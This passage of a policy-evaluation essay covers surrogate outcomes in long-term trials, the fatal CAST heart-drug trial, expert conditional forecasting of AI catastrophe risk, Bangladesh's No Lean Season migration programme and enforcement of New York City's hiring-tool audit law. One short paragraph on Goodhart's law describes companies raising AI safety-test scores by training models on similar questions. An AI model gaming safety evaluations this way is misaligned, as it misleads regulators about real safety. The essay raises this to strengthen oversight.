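The GAIN programme may have been an easy case, since early employment is an obvious predictor of later employment. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine trials in poorer countries that had results from 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. For each trial, they hid the late results, used the control group to estimate how early results relate to late ones, and compared the predicted long-term effect with the measured one.

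The predictions were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation here measures how much the outcome varies among people in the control group.) The true effects averaged only 0.105 standard deviations, so the predictions captured little more than half of the benefit. An error of this size could easily change a decision. If a programme needed an effect of 0.08 to justify its cost, an average programme would meet that threshold, but its predicted effect would fall short.

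One likely reason is that the early surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income through schooling, which a survey records, and through social skills, which it may not. The prediction models also pulled everyone's predicted outcomes towards the average, which shrank the difference between the groups. A model can accurately predict who will earn more and still miss what the treatment changed, and models that predicted individual outcomes better did not give clearly better estimates of the treatment's effect.

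The standard errors were on average 52 percent as large as those from the real late results. But a standard error measures only chance variation, not the error from a false assumption, so the method can give a precise estimate that is wrong.

Treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound on a treatment's benefits, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is risky for any single programme. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09, and if they followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten estimates would have been too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that estimates for a new treatment can be too high if people in the older records received further help later on, because the model may attribute the benefits of that help to their early results.

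There are also reasons to expect less accurate predictions elsewhere. Researchers tend to follow up trials that had strong early effects, and those may be the easiest to predict. Absolute errors were larger for complicated programmes (0.107 standard deviations) than for simple ones (0.059), though with only 16 treatments to compare, the difference could be due to chance.

### The heart drugs that killed patients

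Underestimating an effect by half is a nuisance, but a surrogate can also indicate the wrong direction of effect. In the best-known example, this error led to deaths.

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly, so it seemed that a drug that suppressed them would save lives. The American regulator approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985, for a different and more serious rhythm disorder.

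The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs and then randomized those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the early result that doctors wanted. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

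| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flecainide or encainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Two-thirds of the deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats but could also trigger fatal rhythms, and counting the extra beats did not show this danger. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more of the treated patients died.

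Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. More data on extra beats would not have exposed it. But according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a review of the drug's harms, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. An evaluator who relies on a surrogate should therefore look separately for harms that the surrogate would miss.

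Such reversals seem to be uncommon, at least on websites and apps, where companies have run enough experiments to check. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities did not think reversals were a widespread problem. An analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that in 95 percent of them, the company would have made the same decision about launching a change at two weeks as at two months.

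The exceptions mostly involve changes that attract people now and put them off later. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. Those users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A company that measured only the first month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business. Sigerson and colleagues say that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

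### Why AI policy cannot copy the method

An evaluator of a policy against AI catastrophes cannot complete the first step, which is to learn how late results depend on early measures. That requires records of both, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. If the evaluator fitted the model anyway, every past case would have the same late result, no catastrophe. The model would then predict no catastrophe with or without the policy, so the estimated effect of any policy would be zero.

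There are also too few policies to learn from. Even large online platforms, which run more than 10,000 experiments a year, often have too few long ones to build a surrogate index from experiments alone. That requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measures.

Common harms are more promising. A government could record AI-assisted fraud and each company's safeguards for several years, then learn which safeguards go with less fraud. But a link found among one year's models may not hold for the next year's. Even if it did, safeguards that reduce fraud may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

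A good indicator can also become unreliable once people treat it as a target. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s.

Suppose, in the small job-training example, that the government starts paying the training agency for every participant who has a job after six months. The agency arranges short temporary jobs that end in the seventh month, and early employment rises to 60 percent. Late employment may not have changed, but the index now predicts a late effect of 6 points instead of 3 because it counts these jobs the same as the ones in the older records.

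One of the platform experts called the same thing "metric gaming". Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60. A team that wants to look successful could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that activity would no longer be a sign that people liked the product. Athey and colleagues mention teachers who teach to the test, and recommend using several measures because a trick that improves one may not improve the others. For example, a clickbait advertisement gets many clicks, but the people who click soon leave the website.

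Likewise, if a regulator judges AI companies by their models' scores on a published safety test, the companies can train the models on similar questions and raise the scores without making the models safer. Scores for how well companies keep their promises may have the same weakness. A regulator can keep some test questions secret, change them often, or choose measures that are expensive to fake, such as whether a company delayed a profitable release. None of these steps shows how the measure relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

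### Asking experts instead

Where there are no records, an evaluator can ask people what they think the link is. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to do this at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions. A *conditional tree* is a simplified network of forecasting questions. The final question matters but will not be settled for decades. Experts choose the other questions, which are about earlier events, because the answers should change people's minds about the final one.

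The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version on a forecasting website, includes the final question, which is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It also includes the four earlier questions that were most informative in the study. Candidate questions included whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years from 2023 to 2030.

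A hypothetical expert illustrates what makes a question informative. She thinks an event has a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030, and she puts the risk of catastrophe at 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Her overall risk estimate today must be the weighted average, 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.8%. Learning the answer would raise her estimate by 4.2 percentage points if the event happens and lower it by 1.8 points if it does not, an average change of about 2.5 points.

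A more dramatic event would raise her estimate to 50 percent, but she thinks it has only a 1 percent chance of happening. If it does not happen, her estimate barely changes, from 3.8 to about 3.3 percent. Averaged over both outcomes, her estimate moves only about 0.9 points. The less dramatic question is more useful to someone who has to review a policy in 2030, because its answer is likely to be informative either way.

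The main weakness is that these links are opinions. Researchers estimated the surrogate index from data on thousands of people whose late results were known, but nobody can check the experts' probabilities for the final question before 2100 unless the catastrophe happens first. Evaluators can score the experts on the earlier questions, but skill at predicting revenue in 2030 may not carry over to judging what revenue implies about human extinction.

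The experts also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views of the danger. An indicator that alarms one side may mean little to the other, so a reviewer should report their forecasts separately before averaging them. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects more fundamentally that people often disagree because they think about the problem in different terms, and a fixed list of questions may leave out the ones that matter most to how someone sees the world.

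Forecasts can also help identify promising policies, and the Forecasting Research Institute produces conditional policy forecasts for this purpose. Such forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose experts say that a catastrophe is more likely if a strict AI law passes than if it does not. They may think the law is dangerous, or they may think governments will pass strict laws only after something frightening has happened. To find out what experts think the law itself would do, researchers have to ask them to compare two situations that are identical until the vote.

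## Scaling up and stopping: a migration subsidy in Bangladesh

Funders who distrust forecasts can expand a programme in stages and measure its effect at each stage. The charity Evidence Action did this with No Lean Season, which offered poor households in northern Bangladesh a small loan so that a member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the rice harvest. The approach did well in two of three small trials but failed in a large one. Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019, before the results of a second large trial came in.

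### The first trial

Farm labourers in the Rangpur region have little work between planting and harvest, when food is also expensive. About a third of poor households already sent someone away to work in those months. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, tested whether a little money would persuade more households to do so. In 2008 they offered 1,292 randomly chosen households about $8.50, as a loan or a grant, on condition that someone migrated. Another 608 households received either information alone or nothing.

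The offer raised migration from 36 to 58 percent, and loans worked as well as grants. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), an article by the programme's researchers and managers, spending rose by 30 to 35 percent and each person ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, about one extra meal. One and three years later, without further payment, households that had received the offer were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to migrate, which suggests that they had found migrating worthwhile.

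The gains in food and spending went to the 22% of households that migrated because of the offer, which the researchers call *induced migrants*. A small loan does little for *regular migrants*, who would have gone anyway.

### Expanding before the large trial reported

Evidence Action began developing the programme in 2014 with $250,000 from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with the charity evaluator GiveWell, followed by about $2.7 million more. The next two trials had different results. In 2013 the offer did not raise migration, possibly because of strikes and political violence that year. In 2014 it raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where 14 percent of eligible households received it, and by 40 points where 70 percent did. However, GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018) notes that making the offer to a larger share of households did not produce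 more income per household offered.

A full-scale trial was due in autumn 2017. That February, GiveWell's *Why we’re considering No Lean Season as a potential 2017 top charity* (2017) said the existing evidence might justify a recommendation before the trial's results were available. In November, GiveWell's *Our top charities for giving season 2017* (2017) recommended an $11.5 million grant, enough to fund the work in Bangladesh for three years. GiveWell estimated that the programme did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. This estimate was near the bottom of its list, but GiveWell thought the programme's success might attract money to a new kind of programme.

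GiveWell assumed that the programme at scale would achieve 80 percent of the increase in the more intensive 2014 trial, or about 32 points. It did not formally calculate the 80 percent. Nobody could measure the effect at scale without expanding the programme, so some expansion was reasonable. But one season would have been enough to test the effect, and GiveWell recommended funding three.

### No effect at scale

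In 2017 the programme offered loans to about 158,000 households, nearly ten times as many as the year before. The researchers chose at random which branches of a local lender would take part and which nearby villages would receive offers. They also left one village in the middle of each group without offers, to see whether new migrants were taking jobs from their neighbours.

*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reports that 32 percent of households in the control areas sent a migrant. The offer raised that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −6 to +8, which excludes both the 32-point increase GiveWell had expected and the 22-point increase found in the first trial. The offer also had no significant effect on calories, food spending or income.

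Results on food alone would have been much harder to interpret. Suppose each person in an induced migrant's household eats 500 more calories a day. If the offer induces 22 percent of households to migrate, average intake rises by 110 calories. If it induces 6 percent, the average rises by only 30 calories. The standard error of the 2017 estimate was also 30, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that small. The migration figures showed that the program had failed at its first step, getting people to migrate.

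### Forty thousand loans

The researchers suspected that the problem lay in how the lender managed its staff. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* that managers had expected 72,000 eligible households and set a target of about 40,000 loans, enough for both regular and induced migrants. Staff then found 150,000 eligible households, but local regulations kept the target at 40,000. If a third of those households were regular migrants, loan officers could meet the target by lending only to those 50,000, without reaching any induced migrants.

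The officers had good reason to lend to regular migrants. In a later survey, 85 percent of them said the lender had given them a target, and people who already planned to travel were the easiest to sign up. Regular migrants may also have asked for loans sooner, because the others needed time to make plans. Bryan and colleagues found that an unusually large share of the 2017 borrowers had migrated before, which had not been true in the smaller rounds.

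*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares the lender's records with the trial results. The last row covers only the two districts where the early trials took place, and its figure for 2008 comes from a reanalysis.

| | 2008 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible households that accepted a loan | 64% | 43% | 63% |
| Borrowers who then migrated | 66% | 91% | 70% |
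| Eligible households that migrated with a loan | 42% | 23% | 41% |
| Increase in migration caused by the offer (points) | 18 | 4 | 12 |

A manager who tracked whether borrowers migrated would have thought 2017 was the best year. The figure was high that year, probably because so many borrowers would have migrated anyway. In 2018 the share of eligible households that migrated with a loan was almost the same as in 2008, but the offer caused less new migration, which only a comparison with the control group could show.

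### The second trial and the closure

GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to remove the programme from GiveWell's list of top charities in 2018. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* cut the expected effect from 80 to 40 percent of the 2014 figure, which halved the estimated benefit per dollar. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme that November and, according to NPR's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* (2019), announced that it would not resume unless it could confirm the source of the problem and fix it.

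It already held $15.5 million for the programme, so it could afford to try again. For the 2018 season it dropped the loan targets, restored the stricter eligibility rules and told officers to look for people who would not travel without a loan. The lender made nearly 90,000 loans, and the researchers ran another randomized trial.

In February 2019, Evidence Action's managers heard allegations that someone had forged the programme's government approval and that an official had asked for a bribe. They ended the partnership with the local organisation that ran the programme. Investigators could not corroborate any bribe, but the partner did not fully cooperate and some of Evidence Action's staff gave contradictory accounts.

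Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives the 2017 results and the loss of the partner as the two reasons for the closure. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It expressly did not conclude that migration subsidies fail. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that the loss of the partner was the deciding factor. That loss is not evidence about whether the loans worked, but it made the program harder to continue, and the 2017 results gave managers little reason to make the effort.

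In January 2019 a truck accident at a brick kiln killed 13 people, five of them from households that had received the subsidy. Four of the five were aged 15 to 17, although the programme's rules allowed only adults to use the subsidy to migrate. Evidence Action says it did not make its decision because of the accident, and that the trials showed no sign that the programme increased under-age migration. Another funder, the Global Innovation Fund, suspended its support after learning of the deaths and the alleged financial impropriety.

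### What went wrong?

The 2018 results arrived after the closure. The offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two original districts but had no effect in the six newer ones. *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated the overall effect at 6 points, but in the 2023 version it would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

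If the 2017 result was due to an implementation failure, with loans going to the wrong people, past migrants should be over-represented among the borrowers. They were, so the explanation passes a hoop test. The effect should also recover once the targets are removed. In the original districts it rose from 4 to 12 points, but the standard errors were 5 and 4 points, so the improvement could be chance.

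In 2018 only about half of the households asked remembered an offer, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember one. Mitchell and colleagues use such data to estimate that, among people willing to borrow, officers put nearly twice as much effort into regular migrants as into induced ones. But memory is a poor measure of effort, because someone planning a journey has more reason to remember an offer of travel money, even if the officers treated everyone alike.

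Changed conditions could also have weakened the effect. There was severe flooding in 2017, and people in the region had become less poor, eating nearly 25 percent more calories in 2018 than in 2008. Mitchell and colleagues recalculated the 2008 effect for a population like that of 2018 and got 21.9 points, hardly less than the original. Above-average rain seemed to lower the effect by only about 3 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But 2008 was unusually dry and both later years were wet, so this comparison is weak. The recalculation also can't account for changes that nobody measured.

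The theory itself might fail at scale if thousands of new migrants competed for the same jobs. The first analysis of the 2017 data gave this some support, because it found that migration was about 4 to 7 points lower in villages that were near the programme but received no offers. The later analysis instead found a slight increase in such villages, so competition for jobs is probably not the reason.

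The lack of any effect in the newer districts is harder to explain. These districts border the original ones, and their people had similar incomes and migration histories. Poor targeting could account for the result only if it was much worse there than in the original districts, and there is no clear evidence that it was. Perhaps the cost of travel was keeping fewer people at home in the newer districts, in which case the theory's main assumption did not hold there.

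Implementation failure is the best explanation for 2017, but it does not fully explain 2018. The label may also make the problem sound easier to fix than it was. Officers cannot tell which borrowers would have stayed at home without a loan, so a lender can reward them only for the number of loans they make. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this pushes even competent staff to lend to people who migrate regularly anyway. If they are right, the theory of change lacked an explanation of how officers would find the people whom a loan would persuade to go.

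Randomly assigning loan targets to some branches and not others in the same season would have been a better test. The researchers had designed their trial to detect competition for jobs, so it did not include this comparison. They also could not match the lender's records to their own household surveys, because they had kept the evaluation separate from the delivery to see how the programme would run without their involvement.

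### Stages and stopping rules

That separation may have removed something that made the early trials work. In 2008 the research team visited households itself, and in 2014 it closely supervised the lender. Mitchell and colleagues suggest counting such oversight as part of a programme's cost. Expansion can also provoke a political reaction. The Economist's *More is less* describes a Kenyan charity that improved pupils' test scores by hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts. When the government adopted the idea nationally, a political backlash led to a promise of union representation for those teachers, and an evaluation found no effect on scores.

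One good trial is therefore a reason to run a larger one, which may itself need repeating. Karim Naguib, who worked on the Bangladesh evaluation, later modelled when funders should re-evaluate programs. In the model, funders who relied on a single study did much worse than those who planned when to test again.

Research on the underlying idea has continued. Meghir, Mobarak and colleagues (2019), in *Migration and Informal Insurance*, found that travel subsidies in Bangladesh helped households share risk, a benefit that measures of migration and food do not capture. Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel (2026) instead tested a $90 loan for rural households to spend on consumption during the lean season.

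Before the second trial's results came in, Evidence Action promised not to raise money unless it fixed the problem. This stopping rule made another bad result harder to explain away, and a GiveWell researcher told NPR that the decision "makes us trust them more." But the rule, as NPR reported it, did not specify how large an effect would count as a fix. An effect of 12 points in two districts and none in six could have justified either raising money or stopping.

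A numerical threshold for continuing the programme, set in advance, would have helped. GiveWell's estimate that the programme was worth five times as much as cash assumed that the offer raised migration by about 32 percentage points. If the benefits shrink in proportion, an effect of 12 points is worth about twice as much as cash, and an effect of 6 points about the same as cash. GiveWell's estimates for its other top charities, apart from the one that gives out cash, ranged from 4 to 12 times the value of cash. If Evidence Action had promised to continue only if the offer raised migration by at least 25 points across all eight districts, the 2018 results would have ended the programme even if Evidence Action had kept its partner.

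## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers, so they cannot work out how many obey it. This makes the law harder to judge than the loan programme in Bangladesh, where researchers knew which areas had received offers and could tell that the programme had failed at its first step.

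### What the law requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool*, which is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote, for example by ranking applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. A set of questions and answers for employers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes three main duties:

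- An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the latest results.
- The employer must notify applicants who live in the city 10 business days before it uses the tool.

The central figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

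Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 men (50 percent) and 45 of 100 women (45 percent). The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

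The law is supposed to work through publicity. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe a theory of change that comes down to four steps:

1. Employers commission audits, publish the results and notify applicants.
2. Applicants use this information to avoid biased tools, and regulators and lawyers can use it too.
3. Employers choose fairer tools, or stop using tools, because they fear losing applicants or being sued.
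4. Hiring becomes less discriminatory.

The second step is difficult for applicants because most have no right to a human review instead, so those who dislike a tool can only choose not to apply. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of them to learn how auditors experienced the law. They concluded that the law's theory was faulty because the law did not stop employers from using biased tools.

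### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. They chose 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed as a determined job seeker might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

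The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The results were similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

The law requires nothing of an employer that does not use a covered tool, and an outsider cannot see which employers do, so we cannot conclude that about 5 percent of employers complied. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which a missing audit may be a violation or may mean that the law does not apply. They list seven possible reasons for not finding an audit. The right-hand column below shows what each would mean under the law.

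| Why an outsider might find nothing | Is the employer violating the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
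| It sent its notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because it must post the results clearly |

The number of published reports was the obvious early indicator for this law, but it is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how many employers the law covered. Eighteen reports would mean 90 percent compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6 percent if it covered 300. Tracking the number over time would not help, because a fall could mean either that more employers were ignoring the law or that more had stopped using the tools. One company told the researchers that it complied by using such tools only for jobs outside New York, so the law had changed its behaviour even though it had no audit to publish.

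The uncertainty comes from how DCWP defined a covered tool. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which means the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software, and the law may cover only one of them. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers it and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

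Groves and colleagues say industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. An evaluator could test that claim by comparing the drafts with employers' comments. DCWP published drafts in September and December 2022 and held a public hearing after each, according to its notice of adoption (DCWP, 2023).

Wright and colleagues contacted the employers in their study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but employers had a reason to say so even if it was untrue, and those with something to hide may not have replied.

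### What the published audits show

The existing reports could still show whether hiring tools are fair. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs.

In 53 percent of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3 percent, were that low. The two studies may disagree much less than these figures suggest, because the 53 percent is a share of audits, each of which can contain many ratios. If an audit contains 30 ratios and each independently has a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of all such audits will contain at least one that low. A single low ratio is also weak evidence of bias when it comes from a small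 group, because a few more or fewer selections can change it a lot.

Employers may be publishing mainly their favourable results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. A discrimination case could cost much more than the fine for a single year-long violation, which is at most $547,500. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues, who report these interviews, also found an employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups.

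This evidence doesn't show how often employers withhold audits with bad results. The employer may have taken down its report because it had stopped using the tool, and auditors would gain business from stricter enforcement. Half of the published audits contain a bad result, so employers are not hiding all of them. Some selective publication is likely, but nobody can estimate how much without knowing how many audits remain private.

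Even a complete set of reports would leave some selection rates uncertain, because in 83 percent of the audits the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible rates. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the sex or race of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

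In the example above, suppose 40 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, it passed 45 of 140 women, and the ratio of women's pass rate to men's falls from 0.90 to 0.64. If it passed them all, the ratio rises to 1.21. Across the published audits, 70 percent of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. The assumption is extreme because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming instead that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28 percent of ratios could have been below 0.8.

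DCWP allows auditors to use *test data* when there are too few real records, and it sets no standards for such data. About 16 percent of audit reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not detect bias in the tool.

Using the median can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive scores, and 50 of each are above the median. The published audit would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, which is a ratio of 0.25.

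Renewals may be a better indicator of compliance than the total number of reports. An employer that has published one audit has usually accepted that the law covers its tool, and must have the tool audited every year to keep using it. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 renewals for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports, but a regulator could check by writing to all 12.

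### The Comptroller's audit

DCWP could also demand answers from employers that had published nothing, but it rarely did. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

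The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both DCWP and the Comptroller's staff reviewed. DCWP found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's staff later found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it benefits when employers worry about enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

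These figures do not show how many employers violate the law. DCWP had found the 32 companies in lists compiled by researchers and campaigners. All of them had published audits, so the sample excluded employers that had published nothing. The 17 violations were also only potential, and some may have involved the same company. But if all were real, DCWP had missed at least 16 problems in documents it had already examined. Its staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

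DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling 311, the city's general information line, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports only two real complaints in two years.

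The lack of complaints is almost as hard to interpret as the lack of published audits, because there would be few complaints whether employers were obeying the law or ignoring it. Applicants who receive no notice usually cannot tell that software helped reject them, and DCWP asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool.

In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP would not investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations on its own initiative, or fully investigate those the Comptroller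 had identified. Those steps were the most likely to show whether non-compliance was widespread.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP now has less reason to cite a shortage of resources. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

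There is little public sign that this has reached Local Law 144. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no new rules or enforcement cases and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers*, on the new mayor's first 100 days, leads with settlements involving fast-food and retail schedules and delivery apps. The city also adopted the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect city employees but does not change Local Law 144.

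DCWP may be running investigations it has not announced. But for now the extra staff and money are inputs, and a reviewer would want to know how many employers the department has questioned without waiting for a complaint.

### Repair, replace or repeal

The weak enforcement is an implementation failure, but the law and its rules allowed the wide discretion over coverage. Because of both problems, the early steps in the causal chain failed, so the theory that publicity reduces discrimination has hardly been tested.

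Early signs about the second link are discouraging. Students in Wright and colleagues' study often could not find a notice or report in half an hour, even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the 13 distinct reports from employers in the study explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Clearer reports might work better, but applicants would still not know whether human reviewers were more or less biased than the software.

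The third link has weakened since the law passed. It relies partly on employers' fear of federal action against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency that enforces the protection against such practices, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration was attacking that protection. Less fear of federal action could make employers more willing to publish bad results, but it would also give them less reason to act on those results.

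Fixing the law would start with covering more tools. Wright and colleagues would include any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and would collect all reports in one place. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using a tool, keep old reports online and show how missing data could change the ratios. If employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt, it would be easier to tell whether a missing audit reflected a claimed exemption or a possible failure to comply.

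Even under stricter disclosure rules, employers would have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility of a *safe harbour*, which would protect employers from liability for what they publish. But the fear of being sued is supposed to be one of the things that makes employers choose fairer tools, so a safe harbour might improve disclosure while weakening that pressure. One compromise would be to protect an employer for a limited time while it fixes or replaces the tool.

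The case for replacing the law is that the city should prohibit the harm instead of hoping that publicity will reduce it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a similar approach, in which an employer is liable for a tool's discriminatory effect unless the tool is related to the job, serves a business need, and has no less discriminatory alternative. Liability gives employers a direct reason to avoid biased tools, but someone still has to discover and prove the discriminatory effect, which requires the selection rates that bias audits are meant to provide.

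There is also a case for repealing the law, which costs employers money, has no measured effect on discrimination and may falsely reassure people. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not seem to report how many applicants were in each group. Other laws would still prohibit discrimination. But repeal would end one of the few sources of public data on these tools. Wright and colleagues also think the law is making some employers examine how they use the tools, though their evidence is mainly that a few employers say they have stopped using them.

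It would be premature to repeal the law on the grounds that publicity does not work, and more reasonable to repeal it because the city was unwilling to pay for proper enforcement. If the city fixes the law, two years of a complete register would show how many employers use these tools and how many comply. If most complied and the tools with the worst results kept their customers, the theory that publicity works would have failed a fair test, and the city would have a much better reason to replace the law.

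## Promises made by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

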